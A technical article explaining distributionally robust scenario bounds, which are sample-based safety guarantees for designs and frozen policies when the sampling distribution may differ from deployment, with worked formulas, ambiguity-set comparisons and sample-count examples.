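# Distributionally robust scenario bounds: safety guarantees from samples when the sampling distribution may be wrong

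## What a scenario bound promises and where the sampling distribution enters

A scenario bound is a statistical guarantee for a design that engineers have tested or built using a finite number of random scenarios, such as disturbances, trajectories or whole models of an environment. It limits the probability that the design violates its safety requirement in a new scenario. The distribution of the scenarios can be unknown, but the new scenario must come from the same distribution as the old ones. Distributionally robust scenario bounds relax this condition by limiting the probability of a violation for every distribution in a stated set.

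The subject grew out of optimisation under uncertainty, where Charnes and Cooper proposed the chance constraint in the 1950s. Under a chance constraint, a design is acceptable if it meets its requirement with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk level. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, give values of 0.05 or less as typical for cautious decision-makers. Chance constraints are usually very hard to compute with, even when the distribution is fully known. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, instead draw N constraints at random, enforce only those, and bound the share of the remaining ones that the resulting design might violate.

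Control engineers have used the method ever since, and it is now also used to verify software-controlled systems. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes verification problems with infinitely many constraints, one for each possible state of the system. The scenario method replaces these with constraints at N sampled states. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024), each scenario is an environment, and the bound limits the risk that a policy falls short in a new one.

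### Testing a fixed policy

The simplest case involves no optimisation. We fix a policy, meaning a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does, then draw N scenarios independently from the nominal distribution P and run the policy in each. The policy's violation probability, V_P, is the probability that it violates the requirement in a new scenario drawn from P.

Suppose V_P is larger than ε. Then each test passes with probability below 1 − ε, and all N pass with probability below (1 − ε)^N. To keep this chance of a false pass under some small number β, choose

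N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-6, the formula requires 1,375 tests with no failures. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) treats the same situation for a fixed controller and a randomly varying plant (the physical system under control), and also ties the number of samples to ε and β.

In *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints*, Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2017) distinguish randomness in the samples from randomness in the situation the system later meets. The risk level ε applies to the later situation. The confidence parameter β applies to the samples and limits how often the test procedure would pass a policy that it should fail. β is not the probability that this particular policy is unsafe, because the policy has one fixed violation probability, whether or not we know it.

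The number of tests depends much more strongly on ε than on β. Lowering β from 10^-6 to 10^-12 only doubles the number, to 2,750, while lowering ε from 0.01 to 10^-5 with β at 10^-6 raises it to about 1.38 million. Users can therefore choose a very small β; *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for scenario optimisation, gives 10^-5 and 10^-6 as typical. Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, identifies two intrinsic limits of the method. One is that N grows in proportion to 1/ε, and engineering often needs values of ε at which sampling becomes prohibitive. The other is that the distribution may be ambiguous.

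The calculation holds only if the engineers fixed the policy before they drew the tests. If they try 1,000 policies on the same scenarios and keep one that passes, each unsafe policy has its own chance of passing by luck. Adding up those chances gives a false-pass probability of at most 1,000 × (1 − ε)^N, which raises the required number of tests from 1,375 to 2,062. That number is still practical, but an optimiser searches through infinitely many designs, and the sum then gives no useful bound. The guarantee must instead limit the effect of the search using something other than the number of candidates.

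### Designing from the samples

For convex problems the number of decision variables does that job. Let x be a design with d adjustable numbers, and let X_δ be the set of designs that meet the requirement in scenario δ. The scenario program is

minimise c·x subject to x ∈ X_δ for each of the N sampled scenarios δ,

where c·x is a linear cost. Each set X_δ must be convex, so that any blend of two acceptable designs is itself acceptable. The way δ enters the constraint can be as complicated as one likes. Call the solution x_N. Its violation probability is V_P(x_N), the probability under P that a new δ gives a set X_δ without x_N in it. Since the solution depends on the draw, V_P(x_N) is itself random, and the most one can ask is that it rarely exceeds ε.

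In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, settled how rarely:

P^N{ V_P(x_N) > ε } ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

P^N is the probability over N independent draws from P. C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N, and the sum on the right-hand side is the probability that fewer than d of N independent events occur when each has probability ε. An engineer sets this sum equal to β and solves for N. The theorem assumes that the program has a solution for every sample the engineer might draw. If the solution is not unique, a tie-break rule selects one.

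With d = 1 the sum has a single term, (1 − ε)^N, the same expression as for the frozen policy. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2020) illustrates this with N numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the smallest threshold that none of them exceeds, which is the largest number drawn. The probability that a new number exceeds this threshold is greater than ε exactly when all N samples fall below 1 − ε, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N.

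In general, d matters because a convex program in d variables has at most d support constraints, which are sampled constraints whose removal changes the solution. So at most d scenarios determine the solution, however many the engineer draws, and the others behave rather like fresh tests that the solution happened to pass.

Campi and Garatti turn this into a proof by starting with fully supported programs, which always have exactly d support constraints. In every draw, d samples then determine the solution, and each of the C(N, d) possible selections is equally likely. If the d selected samples produce a design with violation probability α, the other N − d must all satisfy that design, which happens with probability (1 − α)^(N−d). The probabilities of all selections must add up to one for every N, which implies that a design built from d samples alone has violation probability at most α with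 probability α^d. Integrating over α above ε gives the binomial sum. The theorem is therefore an equality for fully supported programs, so no better bound can hold for all convex programs. For programs with fewer support constraints, the probability that the violation exceeds ε is no larger than this sum.

The worked example fits the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 random points in the plane. A strip has a slope, a height and a half-width, so d = 3. The theorem gives confidence of about 1 − 10^-5 that the strip holds at least 99 per cent of the probability, whatever distribution produced the points. An earlier bound, C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d), gives an upper limit of 48.4 on the probability of failure here, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

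For ten variables, ε = 0.01 and β = 10^-5, the theorem requires 2,942 scenarios, while the older bound required 8,675. A frozen policy needs 1,146 at the same levels, so optimising ten variables takes about 2.6 times as many scenarios. The mean violation probability is well below the guaranteed level, at most d/(N + 1), or 0.18 per cent for the strip.

Counting decision variables can still be wasteful, because many large problems have far fewer support constraints than variables. Later bounds therefore read the risk from the solution itself. Campi and Garatti, in *Wait and judge*, show that a program in d variables which turns out to have only k support constraints gets nearly the guarantee of a program that had k variables from the start. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, set out the general form. The complexity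 k is the size of the smallest group of samples that would by itself have led to the same design, with nothing in the group to spare. With confidence 1 − β the violation probability is at most ε(k) = 1 − t(k), where t(k) is the one solution between 0 and 1 of

(β/N) Σ_{m=k}^{N−1} C(m, k) t^(m−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k).

When N = 1,000, β = 10^-6 and k = 0, no sample rules out the design chosen before any data, and the equation gives a risk bound of 1.65 per cent. The test of a frozen policy gives 1.37 per cent for the same numbers. The equation's bound is higher because k was not fixed in advance.

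These bounds require a consistent design rule but not convexity. A rule is consistent if the order of the samples does not affect the design, adding a scenario that the design already handles leaves it unchanged, and adding a scenario that it fails changes it. Training a neural network usually breaks these conditions, so the practical route for a learned controller is to freeze the policy and run fresh tests on it.

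Reading the risk afterwards has two drawbacks. First, as *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) points out, one can't calculate in advance how many samples will bring the risk below a chosen threshold. Second, the confidence applies to the procedure over all possible draws, not separately to the draws that gave the observed k. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (2026) shows that conditioning on the observed complexity alone gives no useful guarantee without more knowledge of the distribution.

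### What "distribution-free" covers

The literature calls all these bounds distribution-free, meaning that they hold for any P and that the engineer need not know P. Schildbach and colleagues stress that even the set of possible scenarios may be unknown. But they also assume that the samples and the actual uncertainty, which is whatever the system meets in use, are all independent and identically distributed. If Q is the deployment distribution, this assumption amounts to Q = P.

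Suppose a braking controller passes 1,375 tests in a simulator that draws road friction between 0.4 and 1.0, but cannot stop in time when friction is below 0.3. On real roads, 5 per cent of journeys meet ice with friction below 0.3. The violation probability is then zero under the simulator's distribution P, but at least 0.05 under the real distribution Q, which is five times the certified level. The certificate is still correct for P. The gap between the two probabilities does not depend on N or β, and another million tests in the same simulator would also pass.

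Even if the simulator covered every road condition, it could still give the wrong violation probability. Suppose the controller failed only for friction between 0.4 and 0.45, which occurs in one in 200 simulated journeys but one in ten real ones. The violation probability is then 0.005 under P and 0.1 under Q. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) treats disturbances missing from the model and disturbances to which the model gives the wrong probabilities as separate sources of ambiguity.

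Samples collected in the field may come from a distribution close to Q, but often the samples come from elsewhere. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, observe that there may be no measurements yet during design, and that the ordinary bound applies only to the nominal distribution. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), the algorithm generates its own noise scenarios, and its guarantee covers the true noise only if that noise is defined on the same probability space. Campi and Garatti even allow P to express only the relative importance a designer attaches to different cases. The theorem still holds, but a violation probability of 1 per cent then means that the cases in violation carry 1 per cent of the total importance, and it cannot be read as a frequency of accidents.

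### Ambiguity sets and the order of the quantifiers

The remedy is to require the guarantee to hold for every distribution in a family, called an ambiguity set, instead of for a single distribution. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe this set as the family consistent with what one knows about the structure or statistics of the problem. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place the approach between two extremes. A set containing only one distribution gives the ordinary problem with known probabilities, while a set containing every distribution on the possible scenarios makes probabilities irrelevant, so the design has to withstand the worst single scenario.

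Most of the sets in what follows have the nominal distribution P at their centre and contain every distribution within some radius of it. The robust guarantee then reads, in order: fix P, the ambiguity set A, the risk level ε and the confidence parameter β; draw N scenarios from P and compute the design x_N; then, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw, V_Q(x_N) ≤ ε for every Q in A. In symbols,

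P^N{ V_Q(x_N) ≤ ε for every Q in A } ≥ 1 − β.

The samples still come from P, so the confidence is a probability under P, while the risk is a probability under Q. The statement applies to real use only under containment, meaning that the deployment distribution lies in A. The parameter β does not include the chance that it lies outside A.

A weaker guarantee looks almost the same on the page:

for every Q in A, P^N{ V_Q(x_N) ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − β.

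The weaker guarantee applies to a Q chosen before the samples are drawn, so the misleading draws can differ from one Q to another. Suppose there are 1,000 distributions, each with its own set of misleading draws of probability 0.001, and these sets do not overlap. The weaker guarantee then holds with β = 0.001. But together the sets cover every possible draw, so the confidence that the design is safe for all 1,000 distributions at once is zero.

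Which of the two guarantees a user needs depends on whether the design can affect Q. If it can't, Q is unknown but fixed before the samples are drawn, and the weaker guarantee is enough. But other drivers may adapt to an automated car, and an attacker may study a finished policy before choosing where to strike. Q then depends on the design, and hence on the samples, so only the guarantee that holds for all Q at once still applies.

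Heinlein and colleagues state both forms, the weaker one in their central lemma and the stronger one when they apply it to scenario programs. Their argument does support the stronger one, because it certifies a smaller risk under P, the adjusted risk level, and a design that meets that level under P is safe for every Q in the set together. (A reader who goes to the paper should know that its opening problem takes the maximum over the set of the probability of *meeting* the requirement. A robust guarantee needs the minimum there, and the lemmas have it right.)

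### Measuring how far apart two distributions are

A radius is defined only relative to a distance, and the choice of distance determines which errors the guarantee covers. The definitions below follow Heinlein and colleagues and *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002). P and Q have densities p and q.

The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event, the supremum over events E of |Q(E) − P(E)|. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals half the integral of |q − p|, where p and q are the densities of P and Q.

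The Hellinger distance is the square root of ∫(√q − √p)² and lies between 0 and √2. Some papers rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, and others use its square, so it is worth checking which convention a paper uses before taking a radius from it.

The chi-square distance is ∫(q − p)²/p. Swapping P and Q changes its value, and authors disagree about which to name first.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, is ∫ q ln(q/p), the average under Q of the log density ratio. Swapping P and Q changes its value too.

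The density-ratio bound M is the smallest number such that Q(E) ≤ M·P(E) for every event E, or equivalently the largest value of q/p. It equals 1 when P and Q agree. Heinlein and colleagues found no name for it in the literature and call it the relative variation distance. In the second braking example, an event had probability 0.005 under P and 0.1 under Q, so M is at least 20.

All five depend only on the ratio of the two densities and on how much probability each value of that ratio has, so it makes no difference where the scenarios lie or how similar they are. The last three are infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to a region where P gives none, as with the icy roads, so a set of finite radius defined by any of them cannot contain such a Q. Total variation and Hellinger distance stay finite in that case.

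The next two start from a distance between scenarios, such as the difference in friction between two roads. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q. On a line, it equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions.

The Prohorov distance (also spelled Prokhorov) between P and Q is the smallest η such that Q(B) ≤ P(B^η) + η for every set B, where B^η contains all points within η of B. Equivalently, by a result Gibbs and Su credit to Strassen, random draws from P and Q can be paired so that the two members of a pair lie more than η apart with probability at most η. A Prohorov set thus allows all the probability mass to move a small distance and a small fraction of it to move any distance. Gibbs and Su also prove that the square of the Prohorov distance never exceeds the Wasserstein distance, so every distribution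 within Wasserstein radius μ of P is within Prohorov radius √μ. Prohorov and Wasserstein sets both lead to safety checks on a neighbourhood of every sample.

A moment set contains all distributions with a stated mean and variance, or other stated averages, perhaps on a stated range of scenarios, so it needs no distance or nominal distribution. The idea goes back to Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how many newspapers a vendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Kuhn and colleagues object that very different distributions can share the same moments. For example, a fair bet on +1 or −1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and so does a quantity that is 0 in 99 per cent of cases and otherwise +10 or −10 with equal chance. A moment set with these values contains both, even if years of data have made one of them implausible. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this looseness prompted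 researchers to build sets around a reference distribution, with a radius that can shrink as data accumulate.

Three examples on a line show how little the measures agree. In the first, P puts probability 1/2 on each of the points 0 and 1, and Q puts 1/2 on each of 0.01 and 1.01. In the second, P is the same, but Q puts probability 0.4 on 0 and 0.6 on 1. In the third, adapted from an example in Gibbs and Su, P puts all its probability on 0, and Q moves one thousandth of it to 1,000.

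| Measure | Both points shifted by 0.01 | 50/50 changed to 40/60 | 0.1% of the mass moved by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Hellinger | 1.41 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| Chi-square | infinite | 0.04 | infinite |
| Kullback-Leibler | infinite | 0.020 | infinite |
| Density-ratio bound M | infinite | 1.2 | infinite |
| Wasserstein | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Prohorov | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
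| Change in mean | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Change in variance | 0 | −0.01 | 999 |

The shifted pair has the largest possible total variation distance because the two distributions have no point in common, yet a slight sensor bias would produce exactly this change. Their Wasserstein distance is small, which fits a change that is probably minor. In the last column, total variation is tiny, but the Wasserstein distance is a hundred times that of the shifted pair, because a rare event far away can count as much as a common one nearby.

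The contrast in the first column is so large because the probability is concentrated on isolated points. Shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 by 0.01 produces a total variation of only 0.004, but M is still infinite because the ratio of the two densities grows without limit in the tail.

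## Divergence and density-ratio sets: certify a smaller risk with more samples

An engineer who can sample only from P can still guard against every Q in a divergence or density-ratio set by requiring a smaller violation probability under P. The adjusted risk level ε′ is the largest level such that every event with probability at most ε′ under P has probability at most ε under every Q in the ambiguity set A.

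The only extra step is to compute ε′ from ε and the radius. The engineer then uses ε′ in place of ε in the ordinary scenario bound, solves for N and draws N scenarios from P. For a frozen policy, this means N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε′) tests with no failures. For a convex program in d variables, N must be large enough that Campi and Garatti's binomial sum, evaluated at ε′, is at most β. The program keeps the same form but includes more scenarios.

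By the ordinary theorem, V_P(x_N) ≤ ε′ with probability at least 1 − β over the drawn samples. Whenever this bound holds, the event that x_N breaks the requirement has probability at most ε′ under P. By the definition of ε′, the same event has probability V_Q(x_N) ≤ ε under every Q in A.

Whether a draw is unlucky depends only on P, so the same draws are good for every distribution in A. The guarantee is therefore the stronger of the two forms set out earlier, and β needs no correction.

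The argument does not use convexity. Heinlein and colleagues state it for any sampling method with a bound of the form P^N{ V_P(x_N) > ε } ≤ F_N(ε), and the robust confidence is then 1 − F_N(ε′). The argument also works in reverse for bounds that give the risk only after the design is finished, such as those based on the complexity k. The engineer takes the certified risk under P and computes the largest probability that any Q in A could assign to an event with that probability under P.

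This result builds on earlier work by several groups. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) rescaled the risk level for density-ratio sets. Jiang and Guan did the same for the Kullback-Leibler divergence and later for other divergences. *Ambiguous Probabilistic Programs* (Hu, Hong and So, 2013) covered both density-ratio and divergence sets in one framework. *Random convex approximations of ambiguous chance constrained programs* (Tseng, Bitar and Tang, 2016) applied the idea to sampled constraints, and Heinlein and colleagues generalised that result.

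### Computing the adjusted level

For a given event E, only its probability a under P and its probability b under Q matter. Recording only whether each scenario is in E discards detail, which never increases a divergence. So if Q is within radius r of P, a coin with bias b is within r of a coin with bias a.

Conversely, given a and b, multiplying the density of P by b/a inside E and by (1 − b)/(1 − a) outside gives a distribution Q with Q(E) = b. The divergence of Q from P equals the divergence between the coins. The worst case over the set is therefore the largest b for which the divergence between coins of bias b and a is within the radius, and ε′ is the value of a at which this worst case equals ε.

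For total variation, the distance between the coins is |b − a|, so b can be at most a + r, and ε′ = ε − r.

For the density ratio, b ≤ Ma by definition, so ε′ = ε/M.

For the Kullback-Leibler divergence the coins must satisfy

b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) ≤ r.

The left-hand side grows as b rises above a. With b = ε, equality gives an equation for a, and the solution below ε is the adjusted level. It has no closed form, but bisection finds it in a few steps.

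The chi-square distance between two coins is (b − a)²/(a(1 − a)), so setting it equal to the radius gives a quadratic equation. If we write each probability as the squared sine of an angle, the Hellinger distance depends only on the difference between the two angles, and a radius r allows a difference of up to 2 arcsin(r/2).

The results in the table use the definitions from the previous section. The third column shows how the number of samples grows as ε falls for a fixed radius. The last column gives the largest radius allowed, when ε is small, by drawing ten times as many samples as the ordinary bound requires.

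| Measure | Adjusted level ε′ | Samples grow like | Radius for ten times the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ε − r | no number is enough once ε ≤ r | 0.9ε |
| Hellinger | sin²(arcsin √ε − 2 arcsin(r/2)) | no number is enough once √ε falls to about r | 0.68√ε |
| Kullback-Leibler | the solution a < ε of ε ln(ε/a) + (1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/(1 − a)) = r | e^(r/ε)/ε | 1.4ε |
| Chi-square | [2ε + r − √(r² + 4rε(1 − ε))] / (2(1 + r)) | r/ε² | 8.1ε |
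| Density ratio | ε/M | M/ε | M = 10 |

The formula in the table is for the Kullback-Leibler divergence taken as the average of ln(q/p) under Q. If a paper bounds the reverse divergence, the average of ln(p/q) under P, the equation has a solution only for r below −ln(1 − ε), which is about ε, and the set behaves much like a total variation set.

Because the worst Q belongs to the set, requiring V_P ≤ ε′ is equivalent to requiring V_Q ≤ ε for every Q in the set, at least when P has events of every probability. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) states this equivalence for divergence sets and notes that the robust constraint is almost as easy to handle as the ordinary one, apart from computing the new level.

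Nemirovski and Shapiro allow a lower limit m on the density ratio as well as the upper limit M, and find that the adjusted level is still exactly ε/M whenever ε ≤ (1 − m)/(M − m). With M = 2 and m = 1/2, this covers every ε up to one third. In that range, knowing that every event is at least half as probable in reality as in the simulator does not reduce the number of samples needed.

Adding a second upper limit can reduce the number of samples needed. Hu and colleagues treat sets that impose a band on the density ratio and several divergence limits together, and they obtain the new level from a small optimisation problem. When a set combines an upper density-ratio bound with a divergence radius, the coin argument shows that the same two-valued Q is the worst case for both limits. The adjusted level of the combined set is therefore the larger of the two separate levels. The engineer needs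 only the smaller of the two sample sizes, which at small ε nearly always comes from the density-ratio bound.

Hu and colleagues also prove that minimising the worst-case violation probability over such a set is equivalent to minimising V_P, the violation probability under P. The worst case rises with V_P and depends on the design only through V_P. A divergence set therefore never changes which of two designs looks safer, and it can't represent a belief that the simulator is more likely to underestimate one kind of failure than another.

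### Small risk levels

Suppose first that the radius is fixed and the engineer wants to certify a smaller risk ε. With a density-ratio bound, cutting ε by a factor of ten takes ten times as many samples, the same as with no ambiguity. With a chi-square radius of r = 0.36, cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about 95 times as many, because ε′ is approximately ε²/r when ε is small compared with r.

The Kullback-Leibler case is far worse, because the adjusted level is close to ε·e^(−1 − r/ε) once r is several times ε. At r = 0.19, that level is about 2 × 10^-11 for ε = 0.01 and about 10^-86 for ε = 0.001.

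With a total variation set, the required number of samples grows sharply as the radius r approaches the accepted risk ε. It doubles at r = ε/2 and is ten times as large at r = 0.9ε, and at r = ε no number of samples is enough. A radius r allows a fraction r of all situations to be replaced by anything, including failures, so no risk below r can be guaranteed.

A cleverer proof would not remove the Kullback-Leibler set's need for so many samples, because the distributions that cause it are in the set. At radius 0.19, one of them puts 1 per cent of its probability on an event that has probability 2 × 10^-11 under P. To rule out failure under that distribution using samples from P alone, an engineer has to distinguish an event of that probability from a slightly more probable one, which takes a number of samples proportional to the inverse of the probability. To need fewer samples, the engineer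 has to know more about Q or about the failures themselves.

### Twenty-five normal distributions

The growth rates compare sets whose radii have no common scale. To make the sets comparable, Heinlein and colleagues require each one to contain the same 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each measure, they search for the normal distribution P whose set can contain all 25 with the smallest radius. At ε = 0.01 they get the following results:

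| Measure | Adjusted level | Radius | Standard deviation of P | Mean of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 0.0049 | 2.05 | 2.03 | 0.15 |
| Chi-square | 0.0003 | 0.36 | 1.75 | 0.05 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.24 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| Hellinger | 0 | 0.23 | 1.48 | −0.02 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0 | 0.19 | 1.59 | 0.00 |

The density-ratio set halves the allowed risk and so roughly doubles the number of samples required. The chi-square set cuts the allowed risk to about 3 per cent of its original value. Heinlein and colleagues report that in this example the density ratio gives the highest adjusted level for every ε below 0.4, and other measures do better only above that.

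Two of the three zeros are exact, and the Kullback-Leibler one is rounded. The total variation zero is exact because the radius of 0.24 is far above ε = 0.01. The Hellinger zero is exact because the radius of 0.23 exceeds the limit at this ε, which is about 0.1, on either of the usual scalings. The Kullback-Leibler formula never gives exactly zero. Putting ε = 0.01 and r = 0.19 into the equation gives ln(ε/a) ≈ 20, so a is about 2 × 10^-11, which the table rounds to 0. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because testing a frozen policy at that level would take hundreds of billions of runs.

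If a failure has probability 0.001 under the distribution at the centre of each set, its probability under other distributions in the set can reach 0.002 for the density ratio, 0.02 for chi-square, 0.06 for Kullback-Leibler and 0.24 for total variation.

This comparison shows that the density-ratio set suits small risks, because its definition limits the probability of every event in proportion to its probability under P. But each set contains far more than the 25 normal distributions it was made to cover. The Kullback-Leibler set requires many samples because it includes distributions that look nothing like a normal one, and the density-ratio set requires fewer because it leaves most of them out. If the true distribution is one of the 25, leaving them out saves samples without weakening the guarantee. But if the engineer is worried about rare events that nobody put into the model, the density-ratio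 set rules out much of that danger by assumption, since an event with probability one in a billion under P has probability at most about two in a billion under any Q in the set.

### Why the nominal distribution must be wider than the true one

The standard deviation of 2.03 in the table is no accident. Heinlein and colleagues derive the density-ratio bound between two normal distributions in closed form. If P has mean m_P and standard deviation s_P, and Q has mean m_Q and standard deviation s_Q, then

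M = (s_P / s_Q) · exp( (m_P − m_Q)² / (2(s_P² − s_Q²)) ), provided s_P > s_Q.

The condition arises because the logarithm of the ratio q/p is a quadratic function of the scenario, and its leading coefficient is negative only if P is wider than Q. The ratio then has a peak, whose height the formula gives. If Q is wider, the ratio grows without limit in the tails, because extreme scenarios are far less likely under P than under Q. If the widths are equal but the means differ, the ratio still grows without limit in one direction.

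This explains why M was infinite earlier, when a normal distribution was shifted by a hundredth of its standard deviation. Sampling from a distribution 10 per cent wider than the true one makes M finite, and the same shift then gives M = 1.1003. For a larger shift, where the true mean may be one standard deviation away from the nominal mean, M has its smallest value, 2.2, when P is about 1.62 times as wide as Q.

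The nominal distribution P is thus a choice, and a poor model of the uncertainty can still be a good distribution to sample from. But a wider P produces harsher scenarios, so a design that must handle them will usually be more cautious, and a frozen policy will fail more of its tests, effects that the sample count doesn't measure.

The density-ratio bound, and with it the number of samples needed, also grows quickly with the number of uncertain quantities. When the means agree, the formula for several dimensions reduces to the square root of the ratio of the determinants of the two covariance matrices. For n independent quantities, each sampled from a distribution wider by a factor c, the bound is c^n. Ten per cent of extra width gives a bound of 1.1 for one quantity and about 117 for fifty. Anyone proposing a density-ratio bound for whole trajectories should calculate this number first,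 because every time step adds new noise.

The condition on widths rests on a more basic one, that P gives positive probability to every region where Q does. Heinlein and colleagues assume this for all the sets they compare. Kuhn and colleagues distinguish the full divergence set from a restricted one that contains only distributions meeting this condition. The two sets differ only for total variation and Hellinger, because the other three kinds already exclude any Q that gives positive probability to a region where P gives none. The formula ε − r protects against such a Q, as long as r includes all the probability Q gives to such regions.

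The condition fails when P is a list of recorded data points. Every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler set around P then puts all its probability on those points, so the set never contains a continuous true distribution. According to *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018), Jiang and Guan deal with this by replacing the list with a kernel density estimate, which spreads each data point into a small bump.

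When a simulator omits some conditions, the remedy is to simulate them. In the earlier braking example, the controller could not stop on ice. The simulator produced no ice, but 5 per cent of real journeys encountered it. If the engineers change the simulator so that one journey in 100 has friction below 0.3, M is at least 5. If M is exactly 5, the adjusted level for ε = 0.01 is 0.002, and the test requires 6,901 journeys without a failure. The controller fails on at least 1 per cent of the simulated journeys, so it has practically no chance of passing. But the engineers must first think of including ice, because no choice of radius would add it to the simulated journeys.

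### The rejection-sampling argument

Madhusudanarao and Singh (2024), in *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems*, derive a guarantee for density-ratio sets in a different way. They start from the rejection method, a standard way to turn samples from P into samples from Q. The method draws a scenario δ from P and accepts it with probability q(δ)/(M·p(δ)). The accepted scenarios follow Q exactly, and on average one draw in M is accepted. Roughly M·N draws from P therefore contain N draws from Q, and the ordinary scenario bound applies to those.

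The engineer does not know Q, so cannot tell which draws would be accepted. Madhusudanarao and Singh observe that this does no harm, because the engineer can keep every draw as a constraint. The extra scenarios only shrink the set of feasible designs.

That remark completes the proof for guarantees that cover the whole feasible set at once. A scenario program needs one more step, which the paper leaves out, because the ordinary theorem covers only the optimal design and the surplus constraints move the optimum. The missing step is to treat the constraints from the rejected scenarios as a fixed part of the problem. Given those constraints, the accepted scenarios are still independent draws from Q, and the theorem holds for any fixed convex domain.

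The number of accepted samples is random, so the engineer needs some slack in the number of draws to be confident of accepting at least N. With the simplest choice of slack, Madhusudanarao and Singh require the larger of 2MN and 2M² ln(1/δ) draws, where δ is the allowed probability of accepting fewer than N. The second term is larger when M exceeds roughly 1/ε. They also optimise the slack, which brings the first term closer to MN.

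For a frozen policy with ε = 0.01, β = 10^-6 and M = 2, the simple choice requires 5,776 tests and the optimised one requires 3,193. The direct argument, which replaces ε with ε/M, requires 2,757.

The direct argument also proves more. Which draws count as accepted depends on Q, so the rejection argument yields a separate set of misleading draws for each Q, and Madhusudanarao and Singh state their result for any given distribution in the set. That is the weaker of the two guarantees, and it would not cover an opponent who responds to the design. (They also work out the best distribution to sample from when the candidates form a finite list.)

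Rejection sampling still helps explain why more samples are needed, because N samples from the wrong distribution are about as useful as N/M samples from the right one.

### Tolerating some failures

Requiring zero failures is very strict when the adjusted level is small. In the example just given, a policy whose true violation probability under P is 0.001, one fifth of the adjusted level of 0.005, would pass all 2,757 tests only about 6 per cent of the time.

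The usual remedy is to allow k failures, with k fixed in advance, and to draw more scenarios. The test then requires

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) ε′^i (1 − ε′)^(N−i) ≤ β.

With k = 10 this takes about 6,900 tests, and the same policy now passes roughly nine times in ten.

Designs can use the same freedom. An optimiser may discard a few of the most awkward scenarios in exchange for a lower cost, provided that the final design violates each scenario it discarded. For a convex program in d variables that discards k scenarios, Campi and Garatti proved in later work that the probability of exceeding ε is at most

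C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ_{i=0}^{k+d−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

This bound also has the form F_N(ε), so the lemma of Heinlein and colleagues applies, again with ε′ in place of ε. The discarding rule can be as elaborate as the designer likes, but it must work from the samples drawn from P.

### The average violation probability

Some users want one number instead of the pair ε and β. That number is the probability that the next situation breaks the requirement, averaged over the random samples. Heinlein and colleagues bound this too. The mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over ε from 0 to 1, of the probability that the quantity exceeds ε. For V_Q(x_N) that probability is at most F_N(ε′), so the mean is at most the integral of F_N(ε′) over ε from 0 to 1.

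For a density-ratio set, the argument is even shorter. V_Q is at most M times V_P, and the mean of V_P is at most d/(N + 1), so the mean of V_Q is at most Md/(N + 1). Heinlein and colleagues obtain a slightly sharper formula from the integral, the average of d/(K + 1), capped at 1. Here K is the number of successes in N independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/M. They interpret the formula as a weighted mean of the ordinary bound over smaller sample sizes. K has the same distribution as the number of scenarios that the rejection method would accept when M is the radius, so both proofs lead to the same formula.

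They test the bounds on a model predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead using random disturbance scenarios. The system has two state variables and the controller plans two steps, so d = 2. In the nominal model, the disturbance is uniform over a square. In the "real" system, it falls only in the four corners of that square, with four times the nominal density, so M = 4.

With N = 1,000 scenarios, the bound on the mean violation probability is 0.2 per cent under P and 0.8 per cent under Q. Heinlein and colleagues repeated the design 800 times and tested each on 40,000 trajectories with the corner disturbances. The robust bounds were slightly above the observed violation probabilities and matched the shape of their distribution well.

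The close fit is partly due to the choice of Q, which Heinlein and colleagues picked as an estimate of the worst case. This system exceeds its limits under large disturbances, where Q is concentrated, so Q raises the probability of failure by nearly the full factor of four. A Q that doubled the frequency of harmless scenarios would have made the bound look very cautious.

Bounding the mean also helps with total variation, because the mean of V_Q is at most the mean of V_P plus r. A radius above the target risk therefore weakens the guarantee but does not make it impossible.

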